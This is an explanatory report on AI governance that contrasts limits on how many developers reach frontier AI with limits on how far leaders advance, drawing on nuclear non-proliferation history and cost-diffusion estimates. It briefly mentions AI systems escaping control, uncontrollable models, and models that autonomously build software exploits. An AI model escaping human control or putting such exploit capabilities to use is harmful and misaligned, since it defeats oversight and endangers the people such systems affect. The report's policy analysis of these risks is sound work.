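# Limiting how many developers reach frontier AI versus limiting how far the leaders advance

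## The two kinds of limit

Governments, researchers and some artificial intelligence (AI) companies have proposed restrictions on developing advanced AI, and most contain one or both of two limits. A limit on numbers restricts how many companies or states can develop or hold AI above a given capability. A limit on level restricts how capable the leaders' AI may become, or how fast it may improve. Export controls that keep the best computer chips from a rival country limit numbers, while a ban on training any system beyond a set size limits level. Nuclear arms control made the same distinction before AI policy did, separating horizontal proliferation, the spread of the bomb to new states, from vertical proliferation, the growth of existing nuclear powers' arsenals.

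People propose the two limits because they fear different things. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments track AI chips and guard models against theft, so that terrorists cannot get help with a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. To deter a great power from racing for dominance through AI, it recommends that rivals maintain a standing threat to sabotage the project. Even perfect chip tracking would not slow the race between great powers, and a truce between them would not stop a criminal group from running a published model.

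### What the rules act on

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. That level keeps rising, so a developer that stops improving its models drops out of the group. The group is small, partly because of cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

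To train a model, a developer runs enormous quantities of text, images and other data through it and adjusts it, over and over, until its outputs improve. All of this is arithmetic. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the process takes, and the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total follows from a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second that each chip sustains × seconds of training

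A cluster of 100,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

Regulators count FLOP because they can do so before a model exists and its abilities can be tested. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, add that chips are physical objects that a government can find, count and withhold, and that very few firms can make the best ones. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and share. Other things being equal, more training compute also gives a more capable model. But the measure is rough. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today may need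 a third of that, or far less, in a year, and a fixed threshold would then miss it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) uses a cost model to describe how such savings help both newcomers and leaders.

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Crossing either threshold brings duties but does not stop a developer from training, so neither is a limit of either kind. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also criticizes such thresholds because they define what developers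 must do as capability rises but leave almost entirely open who else may obtain that capability.

Training produces a model's weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, and can alter it by further training. Barnett puts the size of the best openly available models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Closed weights slow the spread of a capability but do not stop it, because a competitor can train its own model on the outputs of the stronger one. This technique, called distillation, cannot push the frontier forward, as Bengio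 and colleagues note, because it needs a stronger model to copy from.

The leading developers in late 2026 are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Google headed the two main public rankings in the first week of November (Souissi 2026, *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*). But by 3 December Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead on the index that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) uses to compare models over time. The best open-weight model on that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

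Almost every proposal also discusses the automation of AI research, in which models take over the work of writing training code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. A developer with such models can find better algorithms by running them, without a large training run that a regulator could notice. For this reason Barnett classes such models as catastrophically dangerous even if they could do no direct harm. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes two problems that would follow. The first is "adaptation lag", in which safety measures fall behind the leader's own progress. The paper recommends that governments stay informed about the models a company uses internally, for instance through continuous testing. The second is "capability proliferation", in which the results of that progress reach outsiders, and the paper recommends security that can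 withstand very well-funded attackers. Automated AI research would therefore raise concerns about both how far the leaders advance, through adaptation lag, and how many developers reach the frontier, through capability proliferation.

In this literature, "non-proliferation" usually refers to chips and export controls, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also uses it for preventing the spread of AI that can do AI research.

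### Two questions to ask of any rule

A restriction on AI development sets a threshold for capability, or for a proxy such as FLOP. It may limit how many actors can cross that threshold, how far those already past it can go, both, or neither.

| | Leaders unrestrained | Leaders restrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Few developers** | A government bars chip sales to rival countries and lets its own companies train whatever they can afford | A few approved companies have chips, and each needs permission for its next large training run |
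| **Many developers** | Anyone may buy chips, train at any scale and publish the weights | Anyone may train up to a fixed amount of compute, and nobody may go beyond it |

The American export controls of October 2022 aimed at the top left cell. They banned the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations but did not cap what American companies could train. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) belongs in the top right cell. It proposes an international agreement on advanced chips, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and national rules under which developers might need approval before training and again before release. Hendrycks and colleagues also want few developers and restrained leaders, but in their scheme the restraint comes from fear of sabotage instead of from a regulator.

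Barnett describes a regime for the bottom right cell. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and inspect one another's compliance. Everyone could keep running existing models. The number of capable developers could still grow, because followers would catch up with leaders held at the compute limit.

Where the world of December 2026 belongs in the table depends on the capability level at which one draws the line. If the line is the score that Kimi K3.1 Pro shares with the best closed model of 1 September, anyone with the hardware to run a very large model is past it, because Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. If the line is the score of Claude Fable 5.2, only Anthropic had a public model there on 3 December, according to Raschka's figures. A claim that "few" or "many" actors have dangerous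 AI therefore means little unless the speaker names the capability. A limit on numbers and a ceiling are the same rule if no actor is allowed above the line, and they differ only if at least one is.

### One instrument, either limit

A policy's name is a poor guide to which limit it imposes. Sastry and colleagues discuss a crude "compute quota", under which a government caps the number of AI chips that manufacturers may produce each year. The quota is meant to slow the whole field, including the leaders. But it doesn't let the government choose who gets the chips, and scarcity raises their price, which may drive some buyers out of the market. Those buyers are unlikely to be the richest companies, so the quota could reduce the number of developers behind the leaders.

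Whom a chip quota binds matters more than its size. Suppose that chipmakers may sell a million AI chips a year. If the government reserves them for four licensed companies, each can buy 250,000 and newcomers get none. This limits the number of developers but may leave the incumbents better supplied than before. If the government instead opens the same million chips to anyone, with a cap of 50,000 per buyer, twenty companies can train large models and none can pull far ahead by buying more, which limits how far the leaders advance.

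Sastry and colleagues also consider a "compute reserve", a single institution that could impose either kind of limit. A government, or several together, would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price, then sell them or lease time on them at a rate it chose. To slow everyone, it might fill only half of each order and hold back the rest for at least six months. To keep particular actors out, it could refuse large quantities to buyers it had not vetted. The officials in charge could switch between these policies without new authority, and Sastry and colleagues count the power this would give them among the scheme's main drawbacks.

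Licences can also set either kind of limit. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* describes a regime with one licence for creating frontier systems and another for disseminating them. A regulator could limit the number of developers by denying the creation licence to new applicants, or limit how far the leaders advance by denying it to an incumbent for its next, larger model. The dissemination licence affects who obtains a system after it is built.

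### Level, speed and release

A limit on level can be a ceiling, which nobody may pass until the authorities lift it, or a restriction on speed, which lets developers pass any point, but later. The two are easy to confuse because training compute depends on both the number of chips and the training time. A company with half as many chips can still reach 10²⁶ FLOP by training for twice as long, so a cap on chips mostly delays it. A ceiling on FLOP limits the size of the run no matter how long the company trains.

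Proposals to limit the speed of AI development are called pacing. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, defines pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* as moderating the time at which AI above a specified capability arrives in a given jurisdiction. It suggests, among other things, that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. This rule doesn't prohibit any capability, but if it required companies to spend all their compute on customers, none would remain for training. The rule would then be a pause, which caps capabilities at their present level for as long as it lasts.

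Rules on release apply later, when a model leaves its developer. Many AI companies have written such rules for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to stop deploying models if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are in place. A company that keeps this promise can still use the model internally, including for AI research, unless it has promised more than that. Limiting release alone therefore does not lower the level the leaders have reached, and it can hide that level from the public. Raschka's ranking covers only models that the public can use, and he warns that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A ban on publishing weights, however, does limit the number of holders, because every download creates a new one.

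Rules on use apply later still, to what people do with a model they already have. Some policy specialists would have the law mainly regulate use. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) rejects both rules for particular models and rules for particular uses, and argues that the law should cover large developers as organisations. Whom or what the law should regulate is a separate question from whether to limit the number of developers or how far the leaders advance, since a rule for large companies might restrain their progress or only require them to disclose it.

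Rules on how models are used slow the frontier when they restrict the use of AI for AI research. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for this research. The rule would not ban any model or delay any release. According to the group's own modelling, it would allow faster progress than the compute shares at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones, where AI does more of the research. It would also tend to let the public use a new model before its developer could use it to build the next one.

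## How nuclear arms control separated the two

Governments at first treated the spread of the atomic bomb and the growth of arsenals as one problem. In 1946 the United States, then the only state with the bomb, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would take control of all dangerous nuclear activity and the Americans would then destroy their weapons. The Soviet Union responded with a proposal to ban production and destroy all existing bombs within three months. Either plan would have left no state with a bomb, so there was no need for separate limits on the number of nuclear states and the size of their arsenals. Both plans failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites the view that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make the American lead permanent.

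By the early 1960s diplomats were pursuing a narrower aim, "non-dissemination", which meant keeping nuclear-armed states from passing weapons on. Kumar (2020), in *NPT@50*, traces the word "proliferation" to a March 1964 speech by the Indian delegate V. C. Trivedi at the Geneva disarmament talks, probably its first use there. Trivedi wanted the word to cover the manufacture of nuclear weapons by anyone, including the states that already had them. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical draft treaties that prohibited manufacture only by states without nuclear weapons.

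Trivedi replied a month later in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). He argued that new states build the bomb because the existing nuclear powers keep building more, so a treaty has to freeze existing stocks to work. British and French representatives had once made the same argument. The Romanian delegate added that the draft would legalise the division of the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states while the nuclear powers multiplied their arsenals.

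By April 1968, internal Indian notes quoted by Kumar listed among India's objections that the draft treaty did not stop "vertical proliferation". The complaint was not wholly sincere. M. A. Husain, who wrote one of the notes, thought the argument was hard to sustain because most governments understood the treaty to be about dissemination, but he advised India to keep making it to justify not signing. India wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, and it exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Still, the treaty's text supports the objection.

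### What the treaty asks of each side

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* opened for signature in July 1968 and took force in March 1970. The text, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those states are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

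Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Trivedi had noticed that the draft did not forbid one nuclear power to help another build more, and the final text doesn't either. Under Article II, the other states promise not to receive or make nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them.

Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. These safeguards cover all fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, in all their peaceful nuclear activities. The article does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but it forbids every party to export fissile material, or equipment for making it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless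 safeguards apply there.

In return for non-nuclear states giup the bomb, Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of technology. This conflicts with the aim of Articles I and II, which prohibit the spread of nuclear weapons, because a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. Article X allows any party to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests in danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fighting Proliferation* explains that these provisions together allow a state to collect the technology as a member, withdraw, and then legally build the weapon.

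Article VI is the only operative clause in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on existing arsenals. It commits all parties to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no numerical limits or deadline and provides for no inspections. By contrast, the treaty's limit on horizontal proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, is backed by a verification system.

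### Ceilings between the two largest holders

The talks produced agreements, but only between Washington and Moscow. Shaker's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980) discusses the Strategic Arms Limitation agreements of 1972 and 1979, SALT I and SALT II, under Article VI. The INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, START, SORT and New START followed. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), all of these agreements limited the number or types of weapons that the two states kept ready for use. They placed no obligation on any other country, so they did not directly limit how many states had the bomb.

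The United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with SALT I by satellite. Under the INF Treaty, START and New START, the two sides also declared the numbers, types and locations of the weapons concerned and inspected each other's sites. They mostly counted missiles and bombers. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* gives two reasons: delivery systems are a good proxy for the damage a state can do, and nobody had a way to verify the dismantling of a warhead without exposing its design. But a state barred from building more missiles can put several warheads on each one, and warheads taken off a scrapped missile can go into storage. Training compute is also an imperfect proxy for what an AI model can do, so a cap on it would leave gaps too.

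By common estimates, the number of holders and the size of their arsenals then moved quite differently:

| Year | States with the bomb | US warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 6 | 26,000 | 11,600 | 38,200 |
| 1985 | 8 | 21,400 | 39,200 | 61,700 |
| 2020 | 9 | 5,800 | 6,400 | 13,400 |

In the first fifteen years of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Soviet stockpile more than tripled, despite SALT I. The number of nuclear-armed states rose by two, counting India and South Africa. Over the next 35 years, the world stockpile fell by more than three quarters, and the number of nuclear-armed states rose by one. The NPT did not cause the Soviet build-up, and the American stockpile was already shrinking when the treaty took force. A limit on the number of nuclear-armed states can work tolerably well and still leave the leading arsenals free to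 grow.

### Fewer holders than anyone forecast

The horizontal limit looks better still beside the forecasts of the 1960s, as only nine states have nuclear weapons today. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the foundation Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that Kennedy drew on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The study listed eight states that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually built it, two by that date. According to declassified documents introduced in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, American intelligence in the mid-1960s counted up to 15 countries with incentives to acquire nuclear weapons.

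It is harder to establish how much of this the treaty explains. Robichaud writes that early on it resembled a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out. India's test in 1974 prompted suppliers to agree on lists of equipment that they would export only under safeguards. Washington and Moscow pressured their allies and offered them protection in exchange for restraint, and the threat of sanctions or air strikes made a secret programme riskier. Most states that could have built the bomb decided they were better off without it, so the number of nuclear-armed states reflects demand for the weapon as well as the strength of the controls.

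The horizontal limit also placed demands on the nuclear powers. States that gave up the bomb asked who would protect them from those that kept it. According to Shaker, the nuclear powers said the question was too complicated for the treaty and answered it with a Security Council resolution in June 1968, which passed by ten votes to none with five abstentions.

### Whether more holders make war likelier

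The NPT's preamble says that the spread of nuclear weapons would seriously increase the danger of nuclear war. According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), the treaty's first backers feared above all that a new nuclear power could set off a war between smaller states or draw in the superpowers.

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons is better than none. He reasoned that these weapons make the destruction from a war so obvious that even reckless leaders become careful, and that a small arsenal deters as long as a few bombs would survive an attack. Two rivals with the bomb would therefore be less likely to fight than two without it. Scott Sagan, another political scientist, disagreed in a book the two wrote together. He objected that Waltz treats a state as one rational actor, when armed forces with their own habits and interests run the arsenals.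 Officers may favour a preventive strike while a rival's arsenal is still small, leave weapons exposed because hiding them breaks routine, or have accidents and conceal them. Sagan's evidence included near-accidents in the American military, which had more money and experience than most new nuclear states would have.

Whether Waltz or Sagan is right depends on who controls the weapons. Waltz's argument assumes that every nuclear power has something to lose, a known location to retaliate against and firm command of its arsenal. Each one that lacks any of these strengthens Sagan's case. Dombey, in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, takes what he calls the majority view: Waltz may be right that the bomb makes wars between nuclear powers rarer, but a nuclear war would be so horrific that all states should aim to eliminate the weapons. History can't settle the matter, because nuclear powers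 have never fought a nuclear war with each other and only a few pairs of them have been hostile. Even if Waltz is right about states, his argument does not extend to a terrorist group, which has no territory to threaten.

### The unmet half of the bargain

Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, described the NPT in 2000 as a trade in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and states with them promise eventually to give them up. After that year's review conference, the Carnegie Endowment (2000) concluded that international support for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons to more states (horizontal limits) depends on nuclear states reducing their own arsenals (vertical reductions).

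The nuclear powers have never accepted that the Non-Proliferation Treaty strictly binds them to disarm in return for other states forgoing nuclear weapons. In 1968 India told the United Nations that Article VI, the treaty's disarmament clause, was an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it". Lawyers and diplomats still dispute whether disarmament is a duty and whether five states may keep their nuclear privilege indefinitely, as *The global nuclear order and the crisis of the nuclear non-proliferation regime* describes. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that there is an obligation both to pursue negotiations on disarmament and to conclude them. The United States and Russia point to how many warheads they have given up. In 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent, so the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten not to renew it. In 2017 many of them turned to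 a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

The complaint that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm has merit on paper, but it has not undone the limit on how many states have nuclear weapons. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its dispute was over its own weapons programme. Whether a similar bargain over AI could survive a broken promise depends on what the states without frontier AI would be giving up.

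### Testing the analogy on AI

Much of the work that Hatz reviews treats advanced chips as the NPT treats fissile material. The physics of a bomb leaked early, but a lack of enriched uranium or plutonium held most states back, because only large and unusual plants can make them. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck. Belfield's proposed chip agreement copies the NPT for this reason, while draft treaties that cap training compute are closer to SALT.

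Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the nuclear comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, arguing that AI has no input from which governments can reliably exclude others. They cite large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, expect Chinese firms to learn to make substitutes, and note that better algorithms reduce the need for chips. On their account, export controls can delay the spread of a technology but cannot prevent it. This is a strong objection to treating chips as a permanent barrier, but a weaker one to using them for delay. Nuclear controls also delayed the spread of weapons without stopping it, since Pakistan and North Korea eventually got the bomb.

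Model weights are the worse problem because they have no nuclear counterpart. When weights leak, the developer still has them and so does everyone who receives a copy, whereas a state that gives away a warhead has one fewer. Bomb designs can be copied too, but a stolen design is useless without fissile material, while stolen weights spare the thief the expense of training a model. Leaked weights also cannot be taken back. South Africa dismantled its six bombs, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil, but no government can verify that the last copy of a file is gone. An AI equivalent of Article I would have to prevent the first leak as well as deliberate transfers.

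Separating peaceful from military use was difficult under the NPT, and it is harder with AI. An inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and ordinary reactor fuel is enriched far less than a bomb requires. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that one model can draft a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design on the same day without any change an inspector could detect. Robichaud, who thinks the nuclear history is useful for AI, adds that separating military from peaceful uses would not be enough, since people also want to prevent civilian systems from escaping control.

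Private companies develop most frontier AI, whereas governments built the bomb. Companies have commercial reasons to distribute their models as widely as possible, as Horowitz and Kahn point out, and governments had no such reason to distribute warheads. This difference matters less for inspection than critics suggest. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers all peaceful nuclear activity under a state's jurisdiction, whoever owns the plant, and states have let IAEA inspectors into commercial facilities for decades.

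Horowitz and Kahn call the value of the bomb binary, because even a crude one transforms a state's position. They say the value of AI instead rises continuously with performance. The NPT could therefore define a nuclear-weapon state once, as one that had tested a weapon before 1967, and the definition still works. The AI frontier keeps advancing, so a limit on how many developers reach it needs a threshold that somebody keeps updating. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might have a binary effect, though they consider the concept unproven.

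The critics reject different things. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that anyone can stop AI from spreading and would prefer standards for its use, modelled on civil aviation. Dodge and Hochberg want a severe horizontal limit, with the United States denying chips, chipmaking tools and expertise to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They call a vertical limit, meaning a treaty that counts and caps, a category error. They argue that China would cheat while American law would make American companies comply, and that a general slowdown favours whoever is behind. But their examples of smuggled chips and of Chinese customers who reach American models through the cloud are also evidence against their own proposal.

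Baker offers the most concrete reply on verification. The strongest inspection systems in nuclear arms control have had no known major failure, and each grew out of a weaker one. Early IAEA inspections covered only research reactors. Later ones covered declared sites but missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to a bomb before governments tightened the rules. States even told their rivals where their missile bases were. Baker estimates that inspecting large AI data centres could cost no more than nuclear inspection, if engineers first develop ways to check what chips are doing without revealing the data on them. The argument applies to industrial-scale training but not to copied weights.

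Hatz defends the analogy because researchers use it to describe strategic situations, to learn which policies would fail for AI, and to make ambitious proposals discussable. None of these uses requires chips to be much like uranium. This is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't support any particular treaty. According to the review, the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If the same is true of AI, Washington and Beijing would need a shared idea of what a stable balance looks like before they could agree on whom to exclude.

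## How progress lifts leaders and lets followers in

The cost of training an AI model to a given standard falls every year, even if nobody leaks or steals anything, whereas enriched uranium stayed scarce enough for decades to keep most states from building a bomb. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown give this example in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, where they work out who gains as training gets cheaper. Newcomers can afford what only the leaders could before, and the leaders' budgets buy more.

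### One shift, two effects

Training gets cheaper partly because chips improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown cite an estimate that the chips used for machine learning double in operations per dollar about every two years. Algorithms improve too, so a developer needs fewer operations for the same result. Let i be the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h the conversion of money into operations, and f_a the conversion of operations into performance. Then

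performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Both conversions improve with time. Compute efficiency is the two combined: how much performance a dollar of training buys.

Compute efficiency can be drawn as a rising curve on a graph with money on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical. Progress moves the whole curve up and to the left. A developer then needs less money to reach a given level of performance, which is the access effect, and gets more performance from a given budget, which is the performance effect. Efficiency gains that everyone shares always produce both effects, because both come from the same shift. For example, a better algorithm that lets a university train last year's best model also lets the richest company train a better model than it has now.

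Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word, and it rises smoothly. But capabilities, the things a model can do in the world, can appear rather suddenly once performance passes some point.

### Who reaches Capability X, and when

Pilz, Heim and Brown trace how an unspecified "Capability X" reaches three groups of actors. Large compute investors spend heavily to push the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that build AI into their products, spend a good deal but don't try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborations. At first nobody can train a model with X. As efficiency improves, the large investors train one first, then secondary actors can afford to, and eventually an individual can. By then the large investors are well past X and may have found a Capability Y.

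Recent models' cyber abilities have roughly followed this path. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish without help. The company restricted access to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported similarly strong abilities in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but an outside measurement broadly agrees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, gives GLM-5.3 a cyber score of 160 and Mythos Preview 165. By October the best closed models had reached 171.

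In the last stage, however, individuals received X at the same time as everyone else because Z.ai published the weights, so they did not have to wait until they could train such a model themselves.

### Ceilings and uses that favour attack

Leaders keep their advantage only while better performance is worth having. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further gains hardly matter. At such a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so followers close the gap. A legal limit on performance would let followers catch up in much the same way. A leader may still keep its customers, for instance by building its model into products people already use.

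The opposite happens in contests. A trading firm whose model is slightly faster than its rivals' can take most of the profit, so a small lead in performance stays valuable no matter how many others are close behind.

Pilz, Heim and Brown hope that leaders can use their better models to defend everyone else, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even if model performance neared a ceiling, a leader could run many more copies of its model than an attacker could. But this works only where defence is possible, and a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. The leader's advantage offers little protection against uses that favour the attacker, so Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that governments may have to stop the capability from spreading. They draw the same conclusion about models that nobody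 can control. A careful leader might recognise the danger and leave such a model unused, but falling costs would still bring it within reach of less careful developers.

Developers other than the largest investors may be the first to reach some dangerous capabilities. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took in the same year.

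### The follower lag as a formula

The paper's graphs are conceptual and carry no numbers, but the argument is easy to put into figures. The follower lag is the time between a leader's reaching a capability and a given follower's reaching it. Suppose that the cost of training a model with X falls by a factor g every year, and that the leader can just afford X today. After t years the cost is the leader's budget divided by gᵗ. A follower whose budget is r times smaller can pay when gᵗ = r, so

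follower lag in years = ln r / ln g

For example, a follower with one tenth of the leader's budget lags by ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1 years, if costs fall threefold a year, and by one year if they fall tenfold. The lag grows with the logarithm of the budget ratio, so a follower with one hundredth of the leader's budget waits only twice as long.

Estimating how many actors can afford X also requires an assumption about how budgets are distributed. Suppose the number is inversely proportional to the cost. If five actors can afford X today and g is 3, the cost falls ninefold in two years, and 45 actors can then afford it. Nobody has established that budgets follow this rule. If the number grew only with the square root of the fall in cost, 15 actors could afford X after two years.

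### How fast the cost falls

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the yearly gain from hardware at about 1.3 times and the gain from algorithms at about 3 times, which together give a g of 3.9. With the algorithmic gain alone, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes two similar estimates, a guess of about four by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure of about three based on the prices of open models. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) points out that Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023 and mostly cover pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw data.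 It fits a line through the models that used training compute most efficiently at each date from 2023 to 2025, includes the later training stages, and finds that compute needs fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

The higher range may be the better guide to how soon followers arrive, since it describes catching up with results that somebody has already achieved. It is a worse guide to progress in algorithms, because a later model may owe part of its saving to training on an earlier model's outputs, and its developers may have tuned it to the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an estimate in between, with the compute needed to reach a given capability falling several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. It warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and suggests that much of the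 gain may come from better data.

| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Basis | Lag of a follower with a tenth of the budget | Actors able to pay after two years, starting from five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Algorithms, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years | 45 |
| 3.9 | The same, plus cheaper hardware | 1.7 years | 76 |
| 10 | Upper part of the range in Epoch AI's account | 1 year | 500 |
| 16 | Lower estimate from MIRI | 10 months | 1,280 |
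| 60 | Higher estimate from MIRI | 7 months | 18,000 |

The lag is much less sensitive to g than the number of actors is. Raising g from 3 to 60 shortens the lag by nearly three quarters but multiplies the number of actors by 400. The last column is only as reliable as its assumption about budgets. If X cost $500 million at first, after two years it would cost about $56 million at g = 3 and about $140,000 at g = 60, which far more than 18,000 organisations could afford.

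The performance effect is as uncertain as the access effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how much capability rises each year at a fixed budget of training compute. The median estimate is about 0.4 units a year on the paper's own scale, with a range of 0.1 to 1.6.

### When budgets grow and secrets stay in

Pilz, Heim and Brown simplify by assuming that each actor's budget stays constant, that everyone shares equally in efficiency gains, and that actors have only the models they train themselves. They relax all three assumptions later in the paper.

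Training budgets have grown. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If only the leader's compute grows at that rate, a follower whose compute stays at a tenth of what the leader used for X still reaches X after 2.1 years at g = 3. But it takes 3.6 years to catch up to the capability the leader reaches a year after X, and the lag keeps growing. If the follower's compute also grows fivefold a year, its growing budget and the falling cost both shorten the lag, which becomes ln 10 / (ln 3 + ln 5), about ten months. So whether followers fall behind depends heavily on whether they can keep buying more chips.

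Efficiency gains do not reach everyone equally either. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and their own teams probably get them earlier and more cheaply than outside customers do. Small developers may also gain less from methods that are fully public. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more at larger scale. If that is right, the measured g partly reflects the growth of the leaders' own budgets, and g is lower for a follower who trains at small scale.

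### Shortcuts

The remaining assumption, that actors have only what they train, fails most often, and when it fails the lag shrinks.

Published methods raise a follower's algorithmic efficiency towards the leader's, but they are the smallest shortcut because the follower still has to pay for training. When companies keep their methods secret, those methods spread mainly through employees who change jobs.

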